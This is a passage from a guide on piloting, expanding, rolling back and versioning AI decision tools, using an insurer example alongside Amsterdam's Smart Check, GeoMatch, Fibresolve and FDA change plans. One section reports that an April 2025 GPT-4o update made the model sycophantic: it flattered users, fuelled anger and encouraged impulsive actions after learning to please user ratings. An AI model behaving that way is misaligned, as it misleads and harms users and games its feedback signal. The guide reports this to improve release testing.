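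Before the pilot, the insurer should set aside funds to compensate for losses that money can repair. If the harm budget is 30 extra wrong decisions, the insurer can estimate what 30 remedies would cost. A harm budget may be the wrong tool for harms that money cannot repair, such as a missed cancer.

### Staff capacity and rehearsals

A rollback needs enough people to take over the tool's work. This is easy during the insurer's pilot, because handlers still read every claim. It would be harder if the tool later paid 600 low-scoring claims a week and the insurer had cut its staff from 20 handlers to eight. If each handler can read 50 claims a week, the eight could read only 400 of the 1,000 that arrive, so switching off the tool would add 600 claims a week to the backlog. That would make it almost impossible to switch off, even for someone with the authority to do so under the plan.

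Reopening old claims adds to the workload. Suppose the pilot stops after six weeks and 3,000 claims. The insurer's auditors are rechecking all of them anyway, but an organisation that audited only one claim in ten would have 2,700 left to recheck. Two spare handlers, each rechecking 50 claims a week, would need 27 weeks. An organisation should limit its pilot to the number of cases it could reopen in a reasonable time, or arrange for temporary staff in advance.

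A rehearsal tests whether the insurer can stop the pilot and reverse its decisions. On an ordinary day during the induction period, the reviewer asks the duty manager to switch the flags off without warning the handlers. Somebody times how long the flags take to disappear from every screen, including those already open. Analysts then list the affected claims for one chosen day, and handlers reopen 20 of them. The insurer may find that only one engineer has the password, or that the log does not record which handlers saw a flag. It should repeat the rehearsal when the tool gains authority, since skills fade once the tool does more of the work.

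### Automatic and human-decided rollback

*Statement 36* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI asks agencies to define a rollback strategy that protects their data. Agencies should test that a new version is healthy before sending it any traffic, then move traffic over gradually. Software should automatically return the system to the last stable version after any critical failure that the agency defined in advance. A person should analyse any other failure and decide what to do.

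This division works well for faults that a computer can recognise reliably. At the insurer, these might include the tool producing no scores for 15 minutes, flagging more than 40% of claims in an hour, or running an unapproved version. A person would have to judge a report that the flags seem unfair to customers who submit paper claims.

The criteria in *Statement 36* deal with software and data, so an agency needs its own plan for the people whose cases the tool has already affected. It also has to decide how much of the rollback to automate. The insurer can let its sequential test switch the flags off automatically, because a false alarm would only leave it without them for a few days. Reopening thousands of claims and writing to customers after a false alarm would be expensive and would worry the customers, so a person should confirm the fault first.

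Automatic switching is riskier for a tool that acts alone. If software shut down a tool that was paying 600 claims a week, those claims would stop moving until handlers took them over, and the delay might harm customers more than the fault would. The software could instead limit the tool's authority, for example by holding payments above $500 for a person while smaller ones continue. After any automatic stop, only a person should be able to switch the tool back on. Otherwise, an intermittent fault could turn the tool on and off all day, and analysts would struggle to work out which claims the fault had affected.

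## Deciding whether to expand, extend, redesign or stop

When the pilot ends, the insurer's chief risk officer can expand the tool's use, extend the pilot, redesign the tool or the way staff use it, or stop. The gate document settles most of this choice in advance for the use it describes. It helps less if the insurer wants a use the pilot never tested, such as letting the tool pay claims without a handler.

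### Harm and benefit must each pass

Srivastava allows an expansion only if the remaining risk of harm is acceptable and there is enough evidence of benefit, both at the scope the organisation now proposes. A large benefit can't make up for a failed harm test, and a harmless tool that does no good fails too. Each test can end in a pass, a fail or an unclear result:

| | Benefit shown | Benefit unclear | Benefit too small |
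|---|---|---|---|
| Harm within limits | Expand | Extend | Redesign or stop |
| Harm unclear | Extend | Extend | Redesign or stop |
| Harm over limits | Redesign | Redesign | Redesign or stop |

The organisation can conclude that the benefit is too small only if the top of the estimated range is below the minimum it requires. If the range includes values both above and below that minimum, the result is unclear.

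An extension helps only if it can settle what is still in doubt. In one of Srivastava's invented examples, a tool helps staff reconcile accounts, and its estimated effect ranges from a loss of $236,000 a year to a gain of $22,000. The estimate compares staff before and after they got the tool, but the rules require a controlled comparison for a project of that value. The rules call for extending the pilot, and the extension has to add a comparison group because a few more months of before-and-after data would not be enough.

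A redesigned use counts as a new proposal and goes through the gates again. If the harm was over the limit, the tool should stay off in the meantime.

### Results under review do not justify removing the review

The insurer's pilot could pass every test in its gate document and still give little support for paying unflagged claims automatically. In the four-week audit, the tool left 3,404 claims unflagged, of which 56 were bad. Handlers caught 32 of those and let the other 24 through. Without handlers, the insurer would have paid all 56. At $400 per bad claim, the yearly loss on unflagged claims would rise from about $125,000 to $291,000.

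The auditors checked every claim, so they measured what the tool misses by itself. Srivastava's ban on applying evidence from closer review to looser review may therefore seem too strict here, and the audit is a good reason to try automatic payment on a small number of claims. It isn't enough to justify full expansion, because people may change their behaviour once the review ends. A dishonest repairer could notice which invoices the insurer pays within minutes and send more like them. Claims from the period when handlers read everything wouldn't show that response.

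### Carrying results to a larger volume

An increase in volume leaves more room for error. Srivastava's refund recommender handled 300 cases a day in its pilot, and the proposal is to raise that to 1,644, about 5.5 times as many. Srivastava cuts the measured benefit by 15% to allow for the change, and the cautious estimate of yearly value still exceeds the required $100,000. It would do so with any cut of up to about a third.

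The 15% is a judgement based on eight weekly observations. An organisation would have better grounds for this judgement if it raised the volume in steps and measured the benefit at each one. Some faults appear only under heavy use. Penda Health's tool, for example, became too slow because many clinicians were using it at once.

The benefit and the safeguards also need separate allowances for the effects of higher volume. The organisation can't use a 15% fall in savings per refund to estimate how many bad refunds its reviewers will catch when five times as many refunds arrive.

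### When volume outgrows the reviewers

Srivastava's expected-loss check tests whether a safeguard is large enough for the proposed volume. In an invented refund case, 1% of the tool's actions are unsafe, and each one that gets through costs $200. The organisation will accept at most $300,000 of such losses a year. Staff can review 600 randomly chosen refunds a day before payment, and they catch 85% of the unsafe ones they review.

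The expected yearly loss is:

L = 365 × V × q × l × (1 − d)

Here V is the number of refunds a day, q is the unsafe share, l is the loss from each unsafe refund that gets through, and d is the containment, the share of unsafe refunds that staff stop before payment. Requiring L to be no more than the limit A, and solving for d, gives the containment the organisation needs:

d ≥ 1 − A ÷ (365 × V × q × l)

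At 300 refunds a day, the annual loss without review would be 365 × 300 × 0.01 × $200 = $219,000. This is under the $300,000 limit, so staff would not need to stop any unsafe refunds to meet it. At 1,644 refunds a day, the annual loss without review would be $1,200,120, and staff would have to stop 1 − 300,000 ÷ 1,200,120, or 75%, of unsafe refunds.

With 600 reviews for 1,644 refunds, staff see 36% of the refunds. They catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see, which is 31% of all unsafe refunds.

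| Refunds a day | Loss without review | Containment needed | Containment achieved | Loss with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $219,000 | 0% | 85% | $32,850 |
| 1,644 | $1,200,120 | 75% | 31% | $827,820 |

The same formula gives the highest volume the reviewers can support. Once V is larger than the number of daily reviews, B, containment equals the catch rate, r, multiplied by B ÷ V. Putting that into the loss formula gives 365 × q × l × (V − r × B), and keeping this within the limit requires:

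V ≤ r × B + A ÷ (365 × q × l)

The first term is 0.85 × 600 = 510, and the second is 300,000 ÷ 730, or about 411. The ceiling is therefore about 921 refunds a day. In effect, the reviewers make 510 refunds a day safe, and the yearly limit covers the losses from another 411.

A pilot at 300 refunds a day would have passed this check even if the reviewers had caught nothing, so passing it is no evidence that the review would be adequate at 1,644 refunds a day.

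The thresholds are Srivastava's own, and no organisation has tested them in the field. The check treats the unsafe share and the loss per refund as known, but if 2% of refunds were unsafe instead of 1%, the ceiling would drop to about 715 a day. The check also assumes that reviewers will still catch 85% when they are busier, and it counts one fraud of $50,000 as equal to 250 losses of $200.

### Finding a scope that passes

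The organisation could keep the proposed volume by hiring enough staff for 1,451 reviews a day. Srivastava also compares other safeguards:

| Safeguard | Refunds a day | Expected yearly loss | Yearly net value | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,644 | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | No |
| 600 random reviews a day | 1,644 | $828,000 | $740,000 | No |
| Payment first, audit later | 1,644 | $1,014,000 | $992,000 | No |
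| Staff approve every refund | 600 | $66,000 | −$22,000 | Yes |
| Automated checks, with doubtful cases sent to staff | 1,644 | $333,000 | $2,010,000 | No |
| The same automated checks | 1,400 | $284,000 | $1,711,000 | Yes |
| The same checks and a $100 refund limit | 1,644 | $167,000 | $1,576,000 | Yes |

Having someone approve every refund is safe but loses ten cents per refund, because the approver's time and the remaining errors cost more than the tool saves. It also limits volume to 600 refunds a day, so if 1,644 arrived daily, the queue would grow by 1,044 a day. An audit after payment can recover some money but can't prevent wrong payments.

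The design with the highest net value fails because it exceeds the loss limit by 11%. Reducing the volume to 1,400 a day brings it under the limit and avoids $49,000 of expected loss, but gives up about $298,000 of net value, which is calculated after subtracting losses. If the organisation bears every loss itself, turning down the more profitable design makes little financial sense. The limit is easier to defend when customers bear part of the loss, or when the $200 average includes a few much larger losses.

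The organisation also has to show that reviewers catch at least 85% of unsafe refunds. Srivastava counts only results from live tests in which staff face planted unsafe refunds, and only if those results apply at the proposed scope. Reviewers would have to catch 19 out of 19, because if their true catch rate were only 85%, they would do that less than 5% of the time (0.85¹⁹ is about 0.046). To show a rate of 95%, they would have to catch 59 out of 59. If 1% of refunds are unsafe, 59 real cases would take about 5,900 refunds to appear, so planting them is much quicker. But planted cases can't show how common real ones are, or whether staff would recognise a kind of fraud that nobody thought to plant.

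### Amsterdam tests Smart Check without consequences

Amsterdam faced the same choice in 2023 with Smart Check, its tool for screening welfare applications, and had to make it on incomplete evidence.

According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and have the algorithm outperform its caseworkers. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

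The team first ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. That figure depends on how one counts:

| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
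| Applicants wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants without a problem whom the model flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but by the fourth, a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. A model that wrongly flags anyone cannot equalise all four measures between two groups if problems are more common in one group's applications. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

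To correct the bias, the team gave more weight in training to Western applicants whose applications had merited investigation and to non-Western applicants whose applications had not. The gap by nationality almost vanished. The team didn't try to correct other gaps, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

The reweighted model apparently went straight from there to the live pilot.

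### The live pilot and what it could compare

In the pilot, the tool assessed nearly 1,600 applications and marked any that scored above 0.56 for investigation. Over half the cases in its training data had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. If 7% of applications truly merited investigation, a score of 0.56 means a probability of about 9% after correcting for the base rate. The tool may therefore have marked many applicants who had only a small chance of a problem, even though the threshold looked like "more likely than not".

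The city ended up with more investigations that were no better targeted, and with a bias against Dutch nationals and women. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports thinks raising the threshold would easily fix the excess flags, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

The published accounts disagree about whether human screening continued alongside the tool, which affects all these results. MIT Technology Review's article, republished by the Pulitzer Center, describes a human reviewing each application at the same time as the tool. Lighthouse Reports, which worked on the same investigation, writes that the tool "fully replaced" the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. The city's plan for the pilot, described in its Algorithm Register, may explain the difference. An enforcement employee would check each flagged application,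 while other staff processed the rest and could still refer one for investigation. People would then have looked at the applications, but perhaps nobody screened them independently of the tool.

If so, the comparison with caseworkers used their results from an earlier period. That makes the finding on bias even harder to use, because caseworkers had the same bias, and without a parallel comparison the pilot could not show that the tool was less fair than the process it replaced.

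### Whether Amsterdam was right to stop

The tool did not improve on caseworkers, which was enough to rule out expansion under the expansion rule. The remaining options are to redesign it or stop, whatever one concludes about bias.

The project team had a reasonable statistical argument for wanting perhaps another 12 months. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the tool wrongly flagged 11% of women and 9% of men, a relative difference of 22%. With 1,600 applicants, the gap of 2 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 3 points, so it could be due to chance. Another year would have brought several thousand more applications. But the project manager, Paul de Koning, acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the tool did not discriminate, and continuing the live pilot would have exposed more people to possible discrimination. Running the tool with its output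 hidden would have avoided that and still provided most of the evidence.

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, held that the city should never have run the pilot. City staff consulted it from autumn 2021 and dropped some variables, including age, in response to its comments. In March 2022 it nevertheless called for an end to the project, which it said affected citizens' fundamental rights. It also considered the tool disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Better pilot results would not have answered this objection, which is about whether a city may score welfare applicants at all. Elected representatives should settle that question before the first gate. Amsterdam's city councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot.

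Others objected to what happened after the stop. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called it "a decision to go back to the analog process", which had biases of its own. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said her group had always considered the existing process discriminatory, so she did not see human bias as a defence of the tool.

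The evidence supports ending the live pilot but not treating the matter as closed, since the city still had a screening process it knew was biased. The city estimated that it had already spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. That money should not have affected the choice, because neither option would have recovered it. Future spending was a fair consideration, and one councillor wondered whether the city could have hired more people to work with residents instead.

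### What waiting costs

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official who stopped Smart Check, later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that revealed enormous bias. An official who expands a bad tool can expect criticism, but hardly anyone traces the harm from keeping a poor process for another year. Project teams have a different reason to delay, since an extension is easier to announce than a failure.

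The insurer can roughly estimate the money at stake in this choice. Suppose its results are unclear after 13 weeks, and analysts see two possibilities. In the first, handlers check every flag but stop reading other claims, and they find six more bad claims a week than they would unaided. At $400 saved per bad claim and $12 per check, the insurer gains about $1,570 a week across all 1,000 claims. In the second, handlers also dismiss a quarter of the flags. They then find eight fewer bad claims a week than they would unaided, and the insurer loses about $3,580 a week.

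Expansion would add the other 500 claims, gaining about $790 a week in the good case or losing about $1,790 a week in the bad one. It pays on average only if the analysts are at least 70% sure of the good case. If they are 80% sure, expanding at once would gain an average of about $270 a week, so a 13-week extension would forgo about $3,500.

The extension might still be worth it. A mistaken expansion would lose about $70,000 over the following 39 weeks, and at 80% confidence the chance of that mistake is one in five. An extension that caught half of such mistakes would save about $7,000 on average, minus the expected loss from the chance that it leads the insurer to drop a good tool.

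A second 13-week extension would improve the estimate less than the first. Going from 13 weeks to 26 narrows the confidence interval by 29%, but going from 26 to 39 narrows it by only another 18%. This is a good reason for the insurer's rule of allowing only one extension.

### GeoMatch and the difference between slow and stalled

GeoMatch, a Dutch tool for placing refugees, has been in development or on trial for years. It predicts how likely refugees are to find work in each of 35 labour-market regions. The Central Agency for the Reception of Asylum Seekers (COA) started the project in 2021 with the Immigration Policy Lab, a research group from Stanford University and ETH Zurich. In March of that year, the lab announced that the tool was moving towards pilot tests (Immigration Policy Lab, 2021).

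The plan included decision points before the pilot and before adoption. A factsheet from the Immigration Policy Lab (2021) lists tests on past data, a decision on whether to continue, a pilot, and a published evaluation once the pilot had run long enough to be informative. J-PAL's *A Data-Driven Approach to Refugee Integration* describes a planned randomised trial. COA would adopt the tool if the evaluation succeeded.

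The dates since then are less clear. *Woo-verzoek* (Davidson, 2023), a journalist's freedom-of-information request, refers to a pilot or preliminary pilot that began in 2022. The Algorithm Register's *Promising Link with GeoMatch* gives August 2024 as the start date and lists the tool as still in development. *GeoMatch/MisMatch* (Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 35 internal documents, places the tool in a "trial phase" since 2025 and reports neither a trial result nor a formal extension.

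COA's outcome takes a long time to measure, so this history doesn't prove that it kept extending a pilot to avoid a decision. The outcome is whether anyone in a family finds work within a year of moving into permanent housing. COA's target is a rise of 4 percentage points, a third above the baseline, which implies a rise from about 12% to 16%. Detecting that takes about 1,200 families in each group. If COA had started a trial in August 2024 and enrolled families for six months, the last outcomes could not have arrived before February 2026, even if every family had moved into permanent housing immediately.

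Staff behaviour could lengthen the trial. The tool suggests three regions, an employee can add up to three more, and a separate decision-maker chooses among them. If those choices halved the effect to 2 points, COA would need about 4,400 families in each group.

A successful trial might also overstate the benefit of full use. Each region has a limited number of places, so if the tool sends its half of the families to the best matches, it may leave worse ones for the comparison group. Some of the measured gain would then have come at that group's expense, and that part would disappear once every family goes through the tool. COA could reduce this problem by reserving a separate share of each region's places for each group.

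If the tool works as hoped, about 40 of every 1,000 families placed without it will have nobody in work when they otherwise would have had someone. If it doesn't work, waiting spares families from moves that don't help them. Alajak and colleagues think it may do harm. They see a risk of discrimination because country of origin, language and marital status often counted for more than work experience in the model's predictions. The projected savings were €5.3 million a year, or €4.5 million without predictors such as religion and ethnicity. According to the register entry, COA uses data on ethnicity and religion only to check for bias, but country of origin and language can stand in for both. Under the expansion rule, the extra €0.8 million in savings can't offset a failed test for discrimination.

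According to Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*, COA intends a large-scale rollout despite these warnings, and the researchers want it to halt the experiment until outsiders can properly audit the system. In April 2025, another journalist, Schot (2025), asked COA in *Woo-verzoek GeoMatch* for its success benchmarks and its criteria for stopping or continuing the trial. COA may have had them, but if it had published them at the start, with a decision date a few months after the last family's outcome was due, anyone could have told whether the trial was slow or stalled.

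## Approving each version of the tool

Suppose the insurer's pilot passes and the chief risk officer lets handlers see flags on all 1,000 claims a week. The evidence for that decision comes from one version of the tool, with a specific model, threshold and screen layout. If the supplier later retrains the model under the same product name and it catches 60% of bad claims instead of 80%, the pilot's results will no longer apply. An approval should therefore cover a single version and lapse when the version changes, until someone has worked out how much of the old evidence still holds.

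### What counts as a new version

A change to the model, prompt, threshold, data sources, interface or permissions makes a new version. A sensible rule is to send the new version back to the earliest stage whose results the change could alter, and then through each later stage.

| What changes | Example at the insurer | Stage to return to |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier retrains it on newer claims | Test on past claims |
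| Prompt | Analysts reword the request for a confidence figure | Test on past claims |
| Threshold | Analysts raise it from 0.30 to 0.40 | Observation-only mode, on claims they did not use to choose it |
| Data source | A new firm scans the invoices | Observation-only mode |
| Interface | Handlers see the flag before they read the claim instead of after | Live pilot |
| Permission | The tool pays claims under $200 by itself | New gate document, then a small live pilot |

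A new screen layout can change what people do, as Penda Health found when clinicians could not reliably see its red alerts. Another test on past claims would not detect this effect, because the layout leaves every score unchanged.

A repeated stage can be shorter than the original. If a retrained model flags almost the same claims as the old one during a hidden run, handlers will probably treat its flags much the same way. The insurer might then show the new flags to a few handlers for three weeks instead of repeating the 13-week pilot.

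Some changes, such as a security fix to a software library, should not affect the output. Engineers can check this by rescoring 500 stored claims. If every score matches, the old evidence still applies. Someone besides the developer who made the change should also confirm that it is harmless. Software can also compute a fingerprint of each component, a short code that changes whenever the component does, and block any version whose fingerprints do not match an approved record.

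### The release record

A release record sets out which version the organisation approved, for what use and on what evidence. The insurer's might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.0: model file of 14 September 2026, threshold 0.30, live claims feed, screen layout 3, advice only |
| Evidence from the hidden run | 5 to 30 October 2026, 4,000 claims. The tool flagged 224 of 280 bad claims and 372 of 3,720 sound ones. |
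| Evidence from the pilot | 1 March to 28 May 2027, audits complete 18 June. Handlers with flags caught 364 of 455 bad claims (80%), and handlers without flags caught 323 of 455 (71%). The difference has a 95% interval of 3 to 15 points. |
| Approved scope | Household claims, up to 1,000 a week. A handler reads every claim and makes every decision. |
| Known failures | Misses one bad claim in five. Scores are too high to read as probabilities. Nobody has tested it on winter burst-pipe claims, so handlers should read those as if there were no flag. |
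| Approver and date | Chief risk officer, 25 June 2027 |
| Expiry | 30 June 2028, or when any component changes |
| Rollback target | Handlers reading claims without flags. Last rehearsed 16 February 2027. |

Because the approval expires, someone has to decide whether to renew it. Without an expiry date, a version could stay in use for years on old evidence. The insurer should begin the review a few months before that date, so that the flags aren't switched off only because nobody scheduled the review.

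The rollback target changes with each release. When version 2 replaces version 1, version 1 becomes the target, and engineers have to keep it and its data feeds working. A new version can also prevent rollback, for example by saving claims in a format that version 1 cannot read.

Published studies often don't report which version of a model they tested. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) examined 131 studies of approved products that analyse images of the eye. Only 35 of the studies (27%) reported the model version. A clinic that reads one of the other 96 can't tell whether the results apply to the version on sale.

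### Comparing a candidate with the current version

Suppose the supplier offers the insurer a retrained model with new software for reading documents. The insurer runs this candidate in observation-only mode on the same claims that version 1 is scoring, and handlers see only version 1's flags. Suppose also that, as before, 280 of 4,000 claims are bad and version 1 flags 224 of the bad ones.

| Bad claims | Candidate flags | Candidate does not flag | Total |
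|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 flags | 210 | 14 | 224 |
| Version 1 does not flag | 34 | 22 | 56 |
| Total | 244 | 36 | 280 |

The candidate's sensitivity is 87%, compared with 80% for version 1, and it flags 350 sound claims instead of 372. The gain in sensitivity comes entirely from the 48 bad claims on which the versions disagree. The candidate caught 34 of these and version 1 caught the other 14. If the versions were equally sensitive, each of these claims would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time (McNemar's test).

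Scoring the same claims with both versions also makes the comparison more precise, because neither version can benefit from an easier set. The 7-point gain has a margin of error of about 5 points. If each version scored different claims, the insurer would need about 460 bad claims per version for the same precision.

The average hides a problem, though. The candidate misses 14 bad claims that version 1 caught, and nine of those came from people who claim on paper:

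| Bad claims | Version 1 flags | Candidate flags | Newly caught | Newly missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On paper (30) | 24 (80%) | 16 (53%) | 1 | 9 |
| All others (250) | 200 (80%) | 228 (91%) | 33 | 5 |

If the versions were equally good on paper claims, a split as uneven as nine to one would occur about 2% of the time. The insurer checks three groups of customers, so the chance of such a split in at least one group is about 6%. The insurer would learn more from reading the nine claims than from another statistical test. Reviewers might find that most include handwritten invoices and that the new software skips handwritten dates.

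The insurer could have the supplier fix the software and then repeat the comparison. It could also keep version 1 for paper claims and use the candidate for the rest. Together, the two would have caught 252 of the 280 bad claims, or 90%. That combination is a new version, and the insurer would have chosen it using these same claims, so it needs a test on new claims.

Claims that version 1 caught but the new version misses may also do more damage than the same number of claims that version 1 already missed. Handlers have learned which claims version 1 gets right, and may have stopped looking closely at paper invoices it doesn't flag. A hidden comparison can't measure this extra damage, so the insurer should at least tell handlers what the new version does worse.

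The comparison needs audited outcomes because handlers see only version 1's flags, which biases their records in its favour. Auditors can save time by reading only the claims on which the versions disagree, which here means 166 files (the 48 bad claims and 118 sound ones) instead of 4,000. Those files show which version catches more bad claims, but not how many both versions miss.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Fibresolve, a tool that helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease from chest scans. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and a breathing test, and falls back on version 1 when these are missing. The team, which included staff of the tool's maker, ran both versions on the same 300 stored cases, 83 of which had the disease. Version 2 recognised 37 of the 83, compared with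 34 for version 1, and correctly ruled out the disease in 191 of the other 217, compared with 188.

The versions disagreed on only 10 patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and wrong about two. The paper reports a p-value of 1.00 for the comparison, which fits a test of whether the two versions diagnosed the disease equally often (each did so 63 times). A test of whether one version was right more often gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the improvement could be due to chance.

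The maker of Fibresolve had to show only that version 2's sensitivity was not worse by more than 10 percentage points, a margin it fixed in advance. The change was +3.6 points, with an interval from −1.2 to +9.1, so version 2 passed. Under such a rule, five updates in a row could each lose 3 points and still pass against their predecessors, leaving the fifth 15 points worse than the original. Comparing every candidate with the first approved version as well as the current one prevents this. The test used cases from 2005 to 2018, so it could not reveal a fault in today's live data.

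### A seven-stage upgrade pipeline

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, designed a pipeline for upgrading the skills of robots, such as grasping an object. It treats every new version as a candidate that has to earn control:

1. Registration: the system records the candidate's origin, permissions and dependencies, and keeps it inactive.
2. Compatibility: software checks whether the rest of the system can still use the skill, whether existing rules cover everything it may do, whether it behaves as expected, and whether the system could recover if it failed.
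3. Sandbox: the candidate performs test tasks in isolation, with added noise, delays and faults.
4. Shadow running: it receives the same live inputs as the current version but controls nothing.
5. Gated activation: it takes control, with conditions that depend on the setting.
6. Monitoring: software watches for worse performance, rule violations and unusual behaviour.
7. Rollback and audit: the system restores the previous version if necessary and keeps the full history.

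The last stage allows three responses to a version that goes wrong:

| Response | What happens to the version | When the insurer might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rollback | The system removes it from use immediately | It copies customers' data into the wrong files |
| Soft demotion | It returns to the sandbox or to shadow running | It misses more bad claims, and analysts want to find out why |
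| Profile demotion | It stays live only in lower-risk settings | It works well on small claims but not on large ones |

An organisation that can only switch a tool on or off loses the evidence that a version would still produce if it were demoted to an earlier stage, such as shadow running. Demotion does not suit every fault, however, because a version that leaks data in live use could also leak it in shadow running.

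Qin and colleagues tested the pipeline on a simulated robot arm with deliberately faulty upgrades. When every upgrade took effect immediately, 60% of the final activations across 15 runs were unsafe, compared with none under the pipeline. A smaller set of five runs without the pipeline gave 40%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Shadow running found 40% of the faults caught before activation, including every case where the arm kept retrying a task erratically.

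The pipeline's safeguards also limited the gains from upgrading. The arm completed 65.5% of its tasks with no upgrades, 72.9% when every upgrade took effect and 67.4% with the pipeline, so the pipeline kept only about a quarter of the improvement, although differences this small could be due to chance. In another experiment it blocked every faulty version but apparently also rejected 54% to 64% of the harmless ones. (The paper labels this figure false acceptance, which can't be right if no faulty version got through.) Rollback succeeded in about 80% of attempts, so an organisation also needs a plan for when it fails.

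### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided to release the update.

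OpenAI's update had done well in tests on prepared questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could confirm or dismiss their concern, so it had to weigh good test results against a vague impression, and it approved the update based on the results.

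The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked, because the tests judged the model by the same kind of user rating it had been trained on. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. A model that learns to please users will tend to score well when they rate it, whether or not its answers are good for them.

OpenAI had also tested many of the changes in the update separately, and each had looked beneficial. The company believes that together they weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. An organisation should therefore test the exact combination it plans to release, even if each part has passed its own tests.

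The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI now says it will block a release over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests look good. The testers' doubts proved right in this case, but the company does not report how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If that is common, blocking every release that a tester doubts would block most releases. A tester's doubt could instead trigger a short delay in which the team builds a test for it. OpenAI could have asked the old and new versions for advice on bad plans and counted how often each one approved of the plan. A week's delay would have done little harm, since users already had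 a working model.

### When a vendor can change the model

Many organisations use a language model that runs on a vendor's computers, so the vendor can change it without asking them. In its first year, GPT-4o received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT, all under the same name. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it has since promised to announce even subtle updates.

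A vendor's description of an update as minor is unreliable. Qin and colleagues cite research on software libraries in which about a third of releases broke something for users, even though the version label implied they wouldn't.

If the insurer uses such a model, the contract should let it pin the version, which means requesting one exact model by an identifier that the vendor never reuses. The insurer should log the identifier returned with each answer. Pinning may not cover changes the vendor makes to the filters or standing instructions around the model.

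A nightly check can detect some of these changes. The insurer sends the same 200 closed claims to the model each night and counts how many answers differ from the usual ones. A language model's answers vary a little between runs, so analysts first need to measure how many usually differ. If the average is two, eight or more should differ by chance on only about one night in a thousand. The insurer should include many borderline claims, because those answers are likely to change first. A change that affects only one unusual kind of claim could still go unnoticed.

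Pinning also ends when the vendor retires the model. The insurer needs enough notice to test a replacement:

| Step | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Hidden comparison on live claims | 4 weeks |
| Remaining audits | 3 weeks |
| Live pilot | 13 weeks |
| Remaining audits | 3 weeks |
| Total | 23 weeks |

Six months' notice would cover all of this. Three months would cover the hidden comparison but not a full pilot, so the insurer would have to either shorten the pilot or go without the tool for a while. The insurer also can't roll back to a previous version once the vendor has switched it off. It could avoid both problems by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, on its own computers, but it would then have to maintain and secure the model itself.

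### Approving planned changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices get some future changes approved in advance. Its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The maker submits a plan that describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop, test and release them, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then release the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one.

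Other changes may still need a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan does not give general permission for new uses, a device that learns by itself, or unrestricted replacement of the model. Permitted changes can still be large. For example, Fibresolve's maker used its plan to add a second type of neural network and three new inputs.

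Only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). About three-quarters of the plans explained how the maker would notify users. Of those, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions and only 33% on a notice in the software, so a doctor could easily use a new version without knowing it. More countries may adopt such plans, since the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for them, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

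The insurer could write a similar plan for a routine change, such as correcting the scores every quarter to match recent claims. Analysts could release a new correction without asking the chief risk officer if it passed a test on four weeks of audited claims not used to fit it and the tool still flagged 12% to 18% of claims. Any other change would need a new decision.

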